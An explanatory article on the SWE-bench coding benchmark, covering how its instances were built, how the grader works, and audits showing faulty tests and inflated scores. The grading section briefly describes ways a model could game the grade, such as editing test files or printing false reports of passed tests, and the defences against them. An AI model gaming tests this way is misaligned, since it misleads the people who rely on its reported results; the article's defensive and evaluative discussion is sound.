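# SWE-bench and the comparison of locally run language models on it

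## What is SWE-bench, and what does one of its problems ask?

SWE-bench is a benchmark that tests whether language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can repair real faults in existing software. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released it in October 2023, and it soon became a standard measure of how well new models can program. People who run models on their own computers also use it to compare downloaded models with each other, or a compressed copy of a model with the original.

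The problems come from open-source software development. A project keeps its code in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. Each saved state in that history is a commit. A user who finds a fault or wants a new feature writes an issue, a public note on the project's page at the hosting site GitHub. A developer with a solution then opens a pull request, a proposal to change the code, which the maintainers either merge or reject. The change itself is a patch, a text file that lists the lines to delete and add. Most projects also keep unit tests, short programs that call one part of the code and check the result.

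One of the benchmark's simpler problems concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), posting only three lines of code and the error message. The model gets this report and a copy of SymPy from just before the fix, and it has to produce a patch. A test that the model never sees then calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks that it returns the right formula. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a well-made problem because the issue is clear and the test checks exactly what the user complained about.

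Each problem is called an instance. A model resolves an instance if every required test passes after the model has changed the code. The model's score, called the resolved rate, is the share of all instances it resolves.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 instances

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* by extracting problems from the records of existing projects with a largely automatic pipeline. They started with the most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index of Python libraries, reasoning that popular projects have better documentation, clearer contributor rules and more tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 of these projects.

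The first filter used only the pull requests' records, and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed at least one test file. A script found the issues by searching each pull request's title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24", and found test files by searching file paths for words like "test". This left 11,407 candidates, about one in eight.

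The second filter ran the code. For each candidate the pipeline did the following:

1. It restored the repository to the commit on which the developer had based the pull request, and installed the project in an environment suited to that release.
2. It added the new or changed tests from the pull request and ran them.
3. It added the rest of the pull request, the actual fix, and ran the same tests again.

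Jimenez and colleagues kept a candidate only if all of this worked and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed candidates whose first test run produced errors typical of a missing name. If a developer's fix introduces a new function and the test calls it, nobody could pass that test without guessing the function's name. This left 2,294 instances, about one for every forty pull requests at the start.

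The pipeline splits each surviving pull request into two patches. Changes to test files become the test patch, and everything else becomes the gold patch, which is the fix the project's developers wrote. An instance holds the repository name, the starting commit, the issue text, both patches, and two lists of tests: those the fix should make pass and those that passed before and should still pass. The model gets only the code and the issue text. Early comments from the developers' discussion, which may hint at the solution, are in a separate field, and Jimenez and colleagues did not give them to any model.

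### Large repositories, small fixes

The median instance has a 140-word issue and a repository of just under 1,900 files and 400,000 lines, not counting tests. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function. The averages are higher, at 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, because a few fixes are very large; the largest changes 5,888 lines. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the right place to edit and understanding what the surrounding code requires, and little of it comes from the amount of code to write. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a newer benchmark, contains 100 tasks collected from practising engineers. Its median request is about as short, at 148 words, but its median reference solution changes 471 lines.

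The 12 projects contribute very unequally:

| Repository | What it is | Pull requests collected | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | web framework | 16,914 | 850 | 37.1% |
| SymPy | computer algebra | 11,928 | 386 | 16.8% |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 15,159 | 229 | 10.0% |
| Sphinx | documentation generator | 4,931 | 187 | 8.2% |
| Matplotlib | plotting | 16,545 | 184 | 8.0% |
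| pytest | testing framework | 5,147 | 119 | 5.2% |
| xarray | labelled arrays | 3,416 | 110 | 4.8% |
| Astropy | astronomy | 9,469 | 95 | 4.1% |
| Pylint | code checker | 3,848 | 57 | 2.5% |
| Requests | web requests | 2,344 | 44 | 1.9% |
| seaborn | statistical plots | 1,004 | 22 | 1.0% |
| Flask | small web framework | 2,434 | 11 | 0.5% |

Django and SymPy together make up more than half of the instances in SWE-bench. Django has 850 and Matplotlib has 184, although Matplotlib had almost as many pull requests. The filters keep a larger share of pull requests from projects whose developers link each fix to an issue and add a test with it, and whose old versions still install cleanly.

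This mixture of projects affects what a score means. Django fixes are small, averaging 18.5 lines, against 124.8 for xarray. The projects also differ in difficulty. In one of the first experiments, Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, resolved 15.9% of the Requests instances, 6.2% of Django's and 1.9% of SymPy's, though Requests has only 44 instances, so its figure represents just seven fixes. A resolved rate largely reflects performance on Django, and a model that scores well may not do as well on a reader's own code.

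### Mostly bugs, and nobody to ask

Most instances are bug fixes. The projects tag their issues, and among the tags that name a kind of work, Jimenez and colleagues counted 442 for bugs, 39 for regressions (things that used to work but stopped working) and 167 for new features. Developers whom OpenAI hired to review the benchmark in 2024 judged that an experienced engineer who could work out the solution would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original instances.

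Even a short fix can go wrong. In one instance from Sphinx, a documentation heading is badly formatted when a certain setting is on. A model trained by Jimenez and colleagues found the correct function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, so its patch failed a test with the setting off. The gold patch checks the setting first. SWE-bench tests whether a model can change one behaviour in a large, unfamiliar codebase without breaking related ones.

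SWE-bench leaves out much of a programmer's work. The issue is fixed text, so the model cannot get clarification from the user. Nobody reviews the patch for style, speed or readability, although Jimenez and colleagues warned that model-written code was often worse than human code in these respects. The original set is all Python, from libraries so well known that they probably appear in every model's training data. The tasks don't include designing a system from scratch or deciding what to build. A score of 70% means that the model's patches passed the tests on 70% of these repairs. It doesn't measure how much of a software engineer's job the model could do.

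### The versions, and how Verified came about

At least six sets of problems carry the SWE-bench name. Full is the original set of 2,294 instances. Lite is a subset of 300, meant for cheaper runs, with more self-contained problems and a focus on functional bugs. Verified has 500 instances from Full that human reviewers approved, and for most of the benchmark's life, "SWE-bench" in a product announcement has meant this version. Multilingual has the same kind of task in programming languages other than Python. Live keeps adding recent issues so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks, some of which are kept private.

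SWE-bench Verified exists because the automatic pipeline let through many problems that no one could reasonably be expected to solve. In one scikit-learn instance, a user asked why a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose later, in a discussion the model cannot see.

To remove such cases, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 developers who knew Python. The developers examined a random sample of 1,699 instances from the Full set. Three developers independently rated each instance from 0 to 3 on whether the issue described the task clearly enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, with higher scores meaning worse problems. OpenAI used the highest of the three scores on each question, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove an instance.

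The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sample for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample for these and other faults. From the remaining 540 or so instances, it kept as many of the harder ones as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500. The veto rule surely discarded some sound problems, as OpenAI conceded. It also left a set that leans towards quick jobs. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

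The choice of instances alone can double a score. With the best of the freely available programs that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o, its main model at the time, resolved 16% of the Full set and 33.2% of Verified. Part of the rise may come from Verified's larger share of easy problems. But scores also rose among problems of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible problems and not just hard ones. There is no fixed way to convert a score on one version into a score on another, and a model that scores 40% on Verified may well be weaker than one that scores 30% on the Full set.

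Even two scores on Verified may come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch AI, an independent research group, runs 484 of the 500 instances because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, according to its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is usually tiny. For GPT-5 mini, Epoch calculated that leaving out the 16 instances would change the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

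### From 2% to 95%

In the first results, Claude 2 did best but solved only 1.96% of the Full set, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, solved 0.17%. The set-up partly explains these scores. The models could not open files or run anything. A keyword search picked files that resembled the issue, the researchers pasted them into the prompt, and the model had one attempt at writing a patch. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the instances. When the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2's score rose to 4.8%. The models also had trouble formatting patches, and fewer than half of Claude 2's could be applied to the code.

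The first SWE-bench tests included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware because their parameters, the numbers that training produces, are available, whereas developers control the use of closed models such as Claude 2. Jimenez and colleagues found that CodeLlama, an open-weight model from Meta, could not follow the instructions well enough to produce usable patches. They trained two versions of it further on issues and fixes from 37 other projects. The resulting models, called SWE-Llama, could both run on consumer hardware. Each resolved 0.7% of the problems when keyword search selected the files, but the larger one resolved 3.97% when given the right files, not far behind Claude 2.

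Scores next rose when models began working through agent programs, software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code in a loop, looking at each result before deciding on the next step. The benchmark's creators released one, SWE-agent, in April 2024, and the SWE-bench website lists its score on the Full set as 12.47%. By August 2024, the leading entries scored 20% on the Full set and 43% on Lite.

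By June 2026 Verified had little room left for higher scores. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists 95.0% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro for Claude Fable 5, a closed model, and describes both as Anthropic's own measurements. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, credits the 95.0% to Vals AI, an outside tester. The attribution matters because developers choose the agent programs used in their own tests. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, notes that Scale AI's standardised runs of Pro produce scores well below the developers' figures.

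A score of 95% on Verified leaves 25 of the 500 instances unresolved. Epoch AI has estimated that 5 to 10% of Verified is faulty, which would be 25 to 50 instances, so a better model has almost nothing left to gain. The top score on the public part of Pro rose even faster, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for both versions.

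Some developers now compare their newest models on other tests. The software company Cognition released a coding model in November 2026, and its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and others on five benchmarks, none of them a version of SWE-bench. The best scores on those five ranged from 47% to 77%. Models' scores also spread out again on longer tasks. On the engineers' tasks that Pigott collected and selected to be hard for current models, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% and Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to the model with 95% on Verified, earned 46.5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, earned about a third.

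## How is a proposed fix graded?

A program called the grader checks whether a patch resolves its instance. It applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository, runs the project's tests and reads the results. It does not compare the patch with the gold patch. For each instance, the grader's input file lists the instance's name, the model's name and the text of the patch.

### A user name that ends in a line break

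The instance django__django-11099 is small enough to follow all the way through. Its name gives the project and the number of the original pull request. Django has two classes that check new user names, `ASCIIUsernameValidator` for names in unaccented letters and `UnicodeUsernameValidator` for names in any script. Both used to compare the name with the same regular expression, a pattern that describes which texts are allowed:

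`^[\w.@+-]+$`

In the pattern, `^` stands for the start of the text and `$` for its end. Between them, the pattern allows one or more letters, digits, underscores and the characters `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. Grosse pointed out in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django therefore accepted user names that ended in a line break. He suggested starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`, which match only at the very start and end of the text.

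A Django developer found that `^` already worked correctly in these two classes and kept it. The fix changes one line in each class, and Django's current source code still has the new version:

```
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

Two tests cover the change, `test_ascii_validator` and `test_unicode_validator`. Both appear in a later copy of Django's *test_validators.py* from the Linux distribution Debian. Each test lists names that the class must accept and names that it must reject, and in both tests the names to reject include "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. Both tests fail on the old code because it accepts this name, and they pass once `\Z` is in place.

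A careless fix might change only `ASCIIUsernameValidator`, the first of the two classes in the file. Then `test_ascii_validator` passes, but `test_unicode_validator` still fails and the instance stays unresolved. Another wrong fix might replace `\w` in both classes with a list of English letters and digits. That would keep out the line break, but `test_unicode_validator` would fail because the name "René" has to remain valid. A patch that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would pass both tests, although its text differs from the gold patch.

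### From patch to test results

SWE-bench's *Harness API*, which documents the current code of the grader, shows what happens to a submitted patch:

1. The grader starts a container from the image for that instance. An image is a stored file system, here with the repository at its starting commit and suitable versions of Python and other packages. A container is a running copy of an image, separated from the rest of the computer.
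2. It copies the patch into the container and tries up to four commands to apply it. The first requires an exact fit, while the last tolerates surrounding lines that do not quite match. The grader restores the original files between attempts.
3. A script puts the test files from the original pull request in place.
4. The script runs the project's test command, and the grader saves everything the tests print in a log. If the tests exceed a time limit, the grader stops them.
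5. A parser, a small program that knows the log format of that project, extracts the status of each test.
6. The grader looks up every required test and marks it as passed or failed.

The order of steps 2 and 3 has changed since 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues added the tests first and the model's patch second. The official test files now come last, so a model cannot improve its grade by editing them. But if a model renames a method and updates the tests to match, the official tests fail because they still use the old name. For this reason, Epoch AI tells models in its prompt not to modify the tests.

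The test command runs all the tests in the test files that the original pull request changed, and no others. The median instance has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, but the largest has 9,459 tests. In the Django example, the same file also tests the rules for passwords, so a patch that broke those rules would normally fail.

The grader accepts a fail-to-pass test if the log shows that it passed, or that it failed in a way the project's developers had marked as expected. It marks the test as failed if the log shows a failure, an error or a skip, or if the test is missing from the log. The same rule applies to pass-to-pass tests, except that skipped tests are accepted. According to a comment in the code, skipped fail-to-pass tests count as failures because otherwise a patch that caused all of them to be skipped would count as a complete solution.

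A patch could also contain code that prints false reports of passed tests. The grader therefore checks the exit code, a number that shows whether the test command ended normally. If the exit code indicates failure but the log contains no failed test, the grader rejects the whole result. All this applies to the Python projects, but for six JavaScript projects elsewhere in the SWE-bench family, a test counts as passed unless it appears in the log as failed.

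### All the tests or nothing

A patch resolves an instance only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. The score is then:

resolved rate = resolved instances ÷ all instances in the set

A patch that passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests and all of the pass-to-pass tests is labeled "partial" by the grader, but it still scores zero. The patch that corrects only one of Django's two classes would get this label.

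A model fails under this rule if it fixes the reported bug but breaks something else, fixes only half of the bug, or changes nothing that the tests can detect. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the unresolved patches from their first experiments this way and found that most did not make any fail-to-pass test pass. Partial credit would have made little difference for those models, but it could matter more for newer ones. Anyone comparing two similar models can find the status of each test in the grader's report for each instance.

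### Empty patches, errors and time-outs

Many attempts end before the tests give any result. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* explains the categories in the grader's summary, and the code fills in the details:

| What happened | Category in the summary |
|---|---|
| The file has no entry for the instance | incomplete |
| The patch is empty | empty patch; the tests do not run |
| The patch does not apply | error |
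| The container does not start | error |
| The tests exceed the time limit | error |
| The tests crash before any of them reports a result | unresolved |
| A required test fails | unresolved |

All these instances stay in the total and count against the model. The current grader also searches the logs of failed instances for signs of computer problems, such as too little memory or a missing network connection. It lists these as likely infrastructure failures, but they still count as failures, and the user has to repair the environment and grade the instance again. The progress display does not reveal these failures, because a line such as "40 ran successfully, 0 failed" counts only crashes of the grader itself as failures and can appear even when several instances ended in errors.

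The summary contains counts but no percentage, so whoever publishes a score has to calculate it. SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the resolution rate as a share of the submitted instances, which equals the score defined above only if the file has an entry for every instance. A user might instead divide by the number of instances the grader managed to test. The table shows how much the choice of denominator can matter, using results from Jimenez and colleagues' experiment in which the models received the files that needed editing.

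| Model | Resolved | Share of all 2,294 instances | Share of patches produced | Share of patches that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 110 | 4.8% | 5.1% of 2,138 | 7.6% of 1,441 |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 91 | 4.0% | 4.3% of 2,125 | 5.9% of 1,532 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 0.5% | 1.0% of 1,262 | 2.4% of 500 |

Only the first percentage is the SWE-bench score. Leaving out the patches that did not apply raises Claude 2's result by more than half and GPT-3.5's more than fourfold. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, gains most because it failed most often before the tests began. It produced so few patches largely because only 58.1% of the prompts fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The prompts that did not fit were the longest, and Jimenez and colleagues found that models did worse on longer prompts.

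A wrong denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose one copy of a model resolves 300 of the 500 Verified instances without any errors, and a compressed copy resolves 290 but ends in an error on 50. Their scores are 60% and 58%. If the tester leaves out the 50 errors, the compressed copy gets 290 out of 450, or 64.4%, and looks better.

The original grader tried to repair patches that did not apply, and a quarter of the Claude 2 patches that applied in this experiment had needed repair. Formatting is less of a problem now that an agent program usually produces the patch from the edited files with Git, the program that manages the repository's history, in the format SWE-bench recommends. A badly formatted patch might still apply on a user's own computer but fail on the cloud service Modal, where the grader tries only two commands to apply a patch instead of four.

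### One attempt or several

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may resolve an instance on one attempt and fail on the next. The score therefore depends on how many attempts the model gets and how the extra ones are used.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. One run through the benchmark gives an estimate of it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at an instance and c of them resolve it, the usual estimate is:

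pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its instances.

A developer can also generate several patches and submit the one that looks best, perhaps using the tests already in the repository or a second model that ranks the patches. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 100 instances. It resolves 40 of them every time, another 30 on two attempts out of five, and the last 30 never. Its pass@1 is 52% and its pass@5 is 70%. Picking a patch at random for each instance would give 52% on average, and a perfect choice would give 70%. A useful selection method scores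 between the two.

Pass@k measures something different from pass@1, because someone has to know which attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench only the hidden tests can show that, and a programmer with a new bug doesn't have them. Leaderboards report pass@1 by convention, according to CodeSOTA, a website about AI benchmarks. The grader fits this convention because it keeps only one patch per instance, the last one in the file. A system that selects among its own attempts without the hidden tests also submits one patch per instance, but its score depends on both the model and the selection method, and it uses several times the computation. The grader cannot detect how many drafts came before the patch, so a fair comparison needs that number from the developer.

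Calculating pass@k requires grading each set of attempts separately, under its own run name. The grader stores its results and reuses them when it finds the same run and instance again, even if the patch is different. Grading two compressed versions of a model under the same run name and model name therefore returns the first version's results twice.

### When the environment is at fault

A correct patch can fail because of the computer the tests run on. An old version of a project may not work with newer releases of the packages it depends on. Some tests need an internet connection. Others are flaky, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for example because they depend on timing. The type of processor also matters. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* recommends x86_64, the design in most PCs and servers, and describes support for ARM processors as experimental.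 Apple's recent Macs, which many people use to run models at home, have ARM processors.

The first version of the grader was more exposed to such problems. It installed each project directly on the user's machine with Conda, a tool that manages Python packages. Jimenez and colleagues had written one set of installation instructions by hand for each release of each project. They based each set on the newest instance of that release, and older instances had to work with the same packages. The SWE-bench team announced major repairs to the grader in April 2024. While preparing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI still listed unreliable environments among the benchmark's three main faults, because they could make tests fail regardless of what the model had written.

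In June 2024, Jimenez and colleagues released a grader, developed with OpenAI, that uses Docker, a program for running containers. Each container image already includes the operating system's libraries, Python and the packages, so users no longer have to assemble them. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* describes three layers of images: one base that all instances share, about 60 Python environments and a final layer for each instance. Users need at least 120 GB of free disk space, according to the guide, and keeping every image takes about 2,000 GB. Grading the 300 instances of Lite takes 15 to 30 minutes on a computer with 16 processor cores, not counting the time the model takes to write the patches.

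Even with containers, results can differ between machines. Containers share the computer's processor, memory and network connection, so running too many at once slows them down, and tests that normally finish may run into the time limit. SWE-bench advises keeping the number of parallel containers below three quarters of the number of processor cores, and never above 24.

Users can check an installation by grading the gold patches, which are the developers' own fixes. These patches passed the tests when Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark, so they should pass again on any working machine. SWE-bench's *Quick Start Guide* recommends this check. The user enters `gold` in place of the name of a patch file, and the grader takes the fixes from the dataset and treats them as the work of a model named "gold". The guide's example grades a single SymPy instance, which is enough to show that Docker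 and the grader work. Before comparing models, it is better to run the gold patches for every instance in the set more than once, since a flaky test may pass the first time. The grader's code also has a mode that applies no patch. The fail-to-pass tests should then fail, and any that pass can't be used to distinguish a fix from the original bug.

If a gold patch fails, the user can repair the environment or leave the instance out for every model. The list of excluded instances should be settled before anyone looks at the models' results, because dropping whichever instances happened to fail for one model would bring back the problem with the denominator. Epoch AI leaves out a fixed list of 16 Verified instances, whose faults include incompatible packages and tests that need a network connection. If a model resolved everything else and none of these, leaving them out would raise its score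 by 3.2 percentage points, but models have resolved 11 of the 16 in at least one run on other machines. Anthropic later repaired the environments it had left out and has since used all 500 instances.

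## Do the tests pass correct fixes and fail wrong ones?

Even on a machine where every gold patch passes, the grader can misjudge a model's patch because it relies entirely on the tests. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to ask whether the tests would accept every other correct fix or catch every plausible wrong one. As a result, some correct patches fail, which lowers scores, and some wrong patches pass, which raises them.

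### Correct fixes that the tests reject

In 2024 OpenAI described the 500 instances of SWE-bench Verified as "verified to be non-problematic". It checked them again eighteen months later for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), running its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selecting the 138 instances that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each selected instance, and a further team checked every fault they reported.

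The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 instances (59.4%). In 49 of them (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the code that the issue did not mention. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked behaviour the issue did not ask for. The remaining seven (5.1%) had other faults.

The instance pylint-dev__pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. A user asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, to read type hints, which are notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model may make pyreverse read type hints correctly, but if it gives its helper a different name, the test file fails to load and none of its tests can pass. Jimenez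 and colleagues had tried to filter out instances with missing names of this sort when they built the benchmark.

The tests for sympy__sympy-18199 are too broad because they cover three issues, while the model gets the text of only one. That issue concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The developer's pull request closed all three issues and also made the function work when p is not prime. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported fault but failed the tests for the other two issues.

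### A ceiling near 84%

The 82 faulty instances are 16.4% of Verified. If nobody could pass them from the issue and the code alone, a perfect programmer would resolve the other 418 and score 83.6%. Epoch AI's lower estimate of 5 to 10% faulty instances would make the highest possible score 90% to 95%.

Models have already scored above 84%. Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 instances, so it must have resolved at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. One explanation is that some faulty instances can be solved. The engineers' verdict also covered instances that were merely very difficult, and o3 may have solved some of the 138 in a few of its 64 runs. A model can also guess a hidden detail, such as the fairly natural function name `get_annotation`. The other explanation is that models had memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 instances that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the same audit found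 models that could reproduce gold patches.

The true number of faulty instances could also be higher than 82, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those reliably, their tests do not block every solution, but o3 may have used memorized hidden details there too. The figure of 59.4% covers only instances that o3 did not solve reliably, so it does not directly measure the share of faulty instances in Verified as a whole.

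A smaller check by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer unfair rejections. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of projects in the benchmark looked at 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. METR did not choose the patches at random, and with so few issues the true rate could plausibly be several times higher. The result is still compatible with OpenAI's, because most rejected patches are wrong and OpenAI searched where unfair tests were most likely to be.

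Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without saying which instances its engineers had judged faulty, so other testers cannot exclude them and calculate a model's score on the remaining 418.

### Wrong fixes that the tests accept

The developers who reviewed Verified in 2024 did not rate whether the tests would pass wrong fixes, so there was little reason to expect the tests to fail all of them.

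*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that SWE-agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4, had produced for the Full set and that had passed all the tests. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. These 78 patches are 31% of those that passed. On Verified, 25 of the same system's 112 passing patches, or 22%, fell into these groups.

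The reported fall in the score on the Full set, from 12.47% to 3.97%, overstates the effect of weak tests, because the lower figure also excludes 82 patches whose solution was already given in the issue or its comments and 35 whose logs did not confirm that all the tests had passed. Excluding only those 35 gives a score of 10.9%, which weak tests alone would lower to 7.5%.

People who judge patches by reading them can also be wrong. Aleithan and colleagues call one patch incorrect that lets Django go through a set of items in reverse order. They object that it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, do the same thing.

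A failing test is firmer evidence. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on the gold patches and the models' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something. One task requires the plotting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test uses data with gaps in both x and y. A patch by an IBM agent removes the gaps from each list separately, so when only x has a gap, the lists differ in length and the function stops with an error.

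They found 26 such instances in Verified, and 92 of the 584 patches that passed those instances were wrong. Another 79 wrong patches passed because of faults in the grader's log parser. For example, when Django's log spread one test over two lines, the parser could mistake a comment for the test's name. Correcting both problems changed the positions of 11 of the 45 entries on the Verified leaderboard, though scores near the top fell by only about one point. The leader dropped from 55.0% to 53.6% and the runner-up from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied.

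The grader runs only the test files from the original pull request, so it also misses faults that the project's other tests would catch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three agent programs. On average, 7.8% of the patches broke something that worked with the gold patch, and counting these as failures lowered the scores by 4.5 points. One patch changed how Django writes session data in an older format. It passed the official tests but failed a test in another file that reads such data back.

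They then had a small model, GPT-4o mini, write tests designed to pass on one patch and fail on the other. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour between the model's patch and the gold patch in 29.6% of cases. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
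| Impossible to decide from the issue and the code | 51 | 66.2% |

If the sample is typical, about 11% of the passing patches were certainly wrong, including those that only the developers' own tests had caught. That would inflate the three scores by about 6.4 points on average. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

The treatment of undecided patches also affects comparisons. LearnByInteract scored 60.2% and OpenHands 53.0%, a gap of 7.2 points. Wang and colleagues report that discarding every patch that behaves differently from the gold patch shrinks the gap to 2.2 points. Discarding only the patches that failed the developers' own tests leaves it at 6.4 points.

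*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest of these studies, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best entries on the Verified leaderboard. GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines of code that each gold patch affects. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then further tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the collected patches, whereas the extra tests from *UTBoost* rejected 1.0% of them. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the entry that had held it dropped to fifth place. All 30 entries changed position, but the old and new orders remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones). Many of the entries had started less than a point apart.

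Stricter tests can bring back the problem of rejecting correct fixes. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their own tests and corrected some, in 53 of the 500 instances, that were too closely tied to the gold patch. Leaving those instances out would reduce the share of rejected patches to 15.2%. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django instance, the fix has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 models' patches do not. Those patches work for ordinary passwords but fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. A careful programmer would probably include the conversion, but fixing the reported problem does not require it.

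At least one in ten passing patches on Verified is probably wrong, and the share may be as high as one in five. Estimates above that depend on how one counts behaviour that the issue did not specify.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Maintainers can also reject a patch that is correct. For its 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 Verified instances, written by five models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed the patches on GitHub as they normally would, without being told who had written each one, and decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

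The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and would have merged 68% of them, although their projects had merged them all. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate counts as reaching 50% of the human level. The merge rates were on average 24 points below the grader's scores after this adjustment and 35 points below without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

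Some of these patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and GPT-5 did noticeably worse than the Claude models in these respects. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism. METR suggests that better instructions might remove many of the faults, and does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The comparison was lenient in other respects, since the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that contributors add tests.

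Newer models still fall short when their patches are judged by maintainers' standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches by criteria derived from those standards, and a patch that misses an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result in October 2026, at 45.5%. The tasks are larger than those in Verified, so this figure cannot be compared directly with METR's.

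### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

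The audit began with an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the repository and the ability to run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers judged each task independently before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

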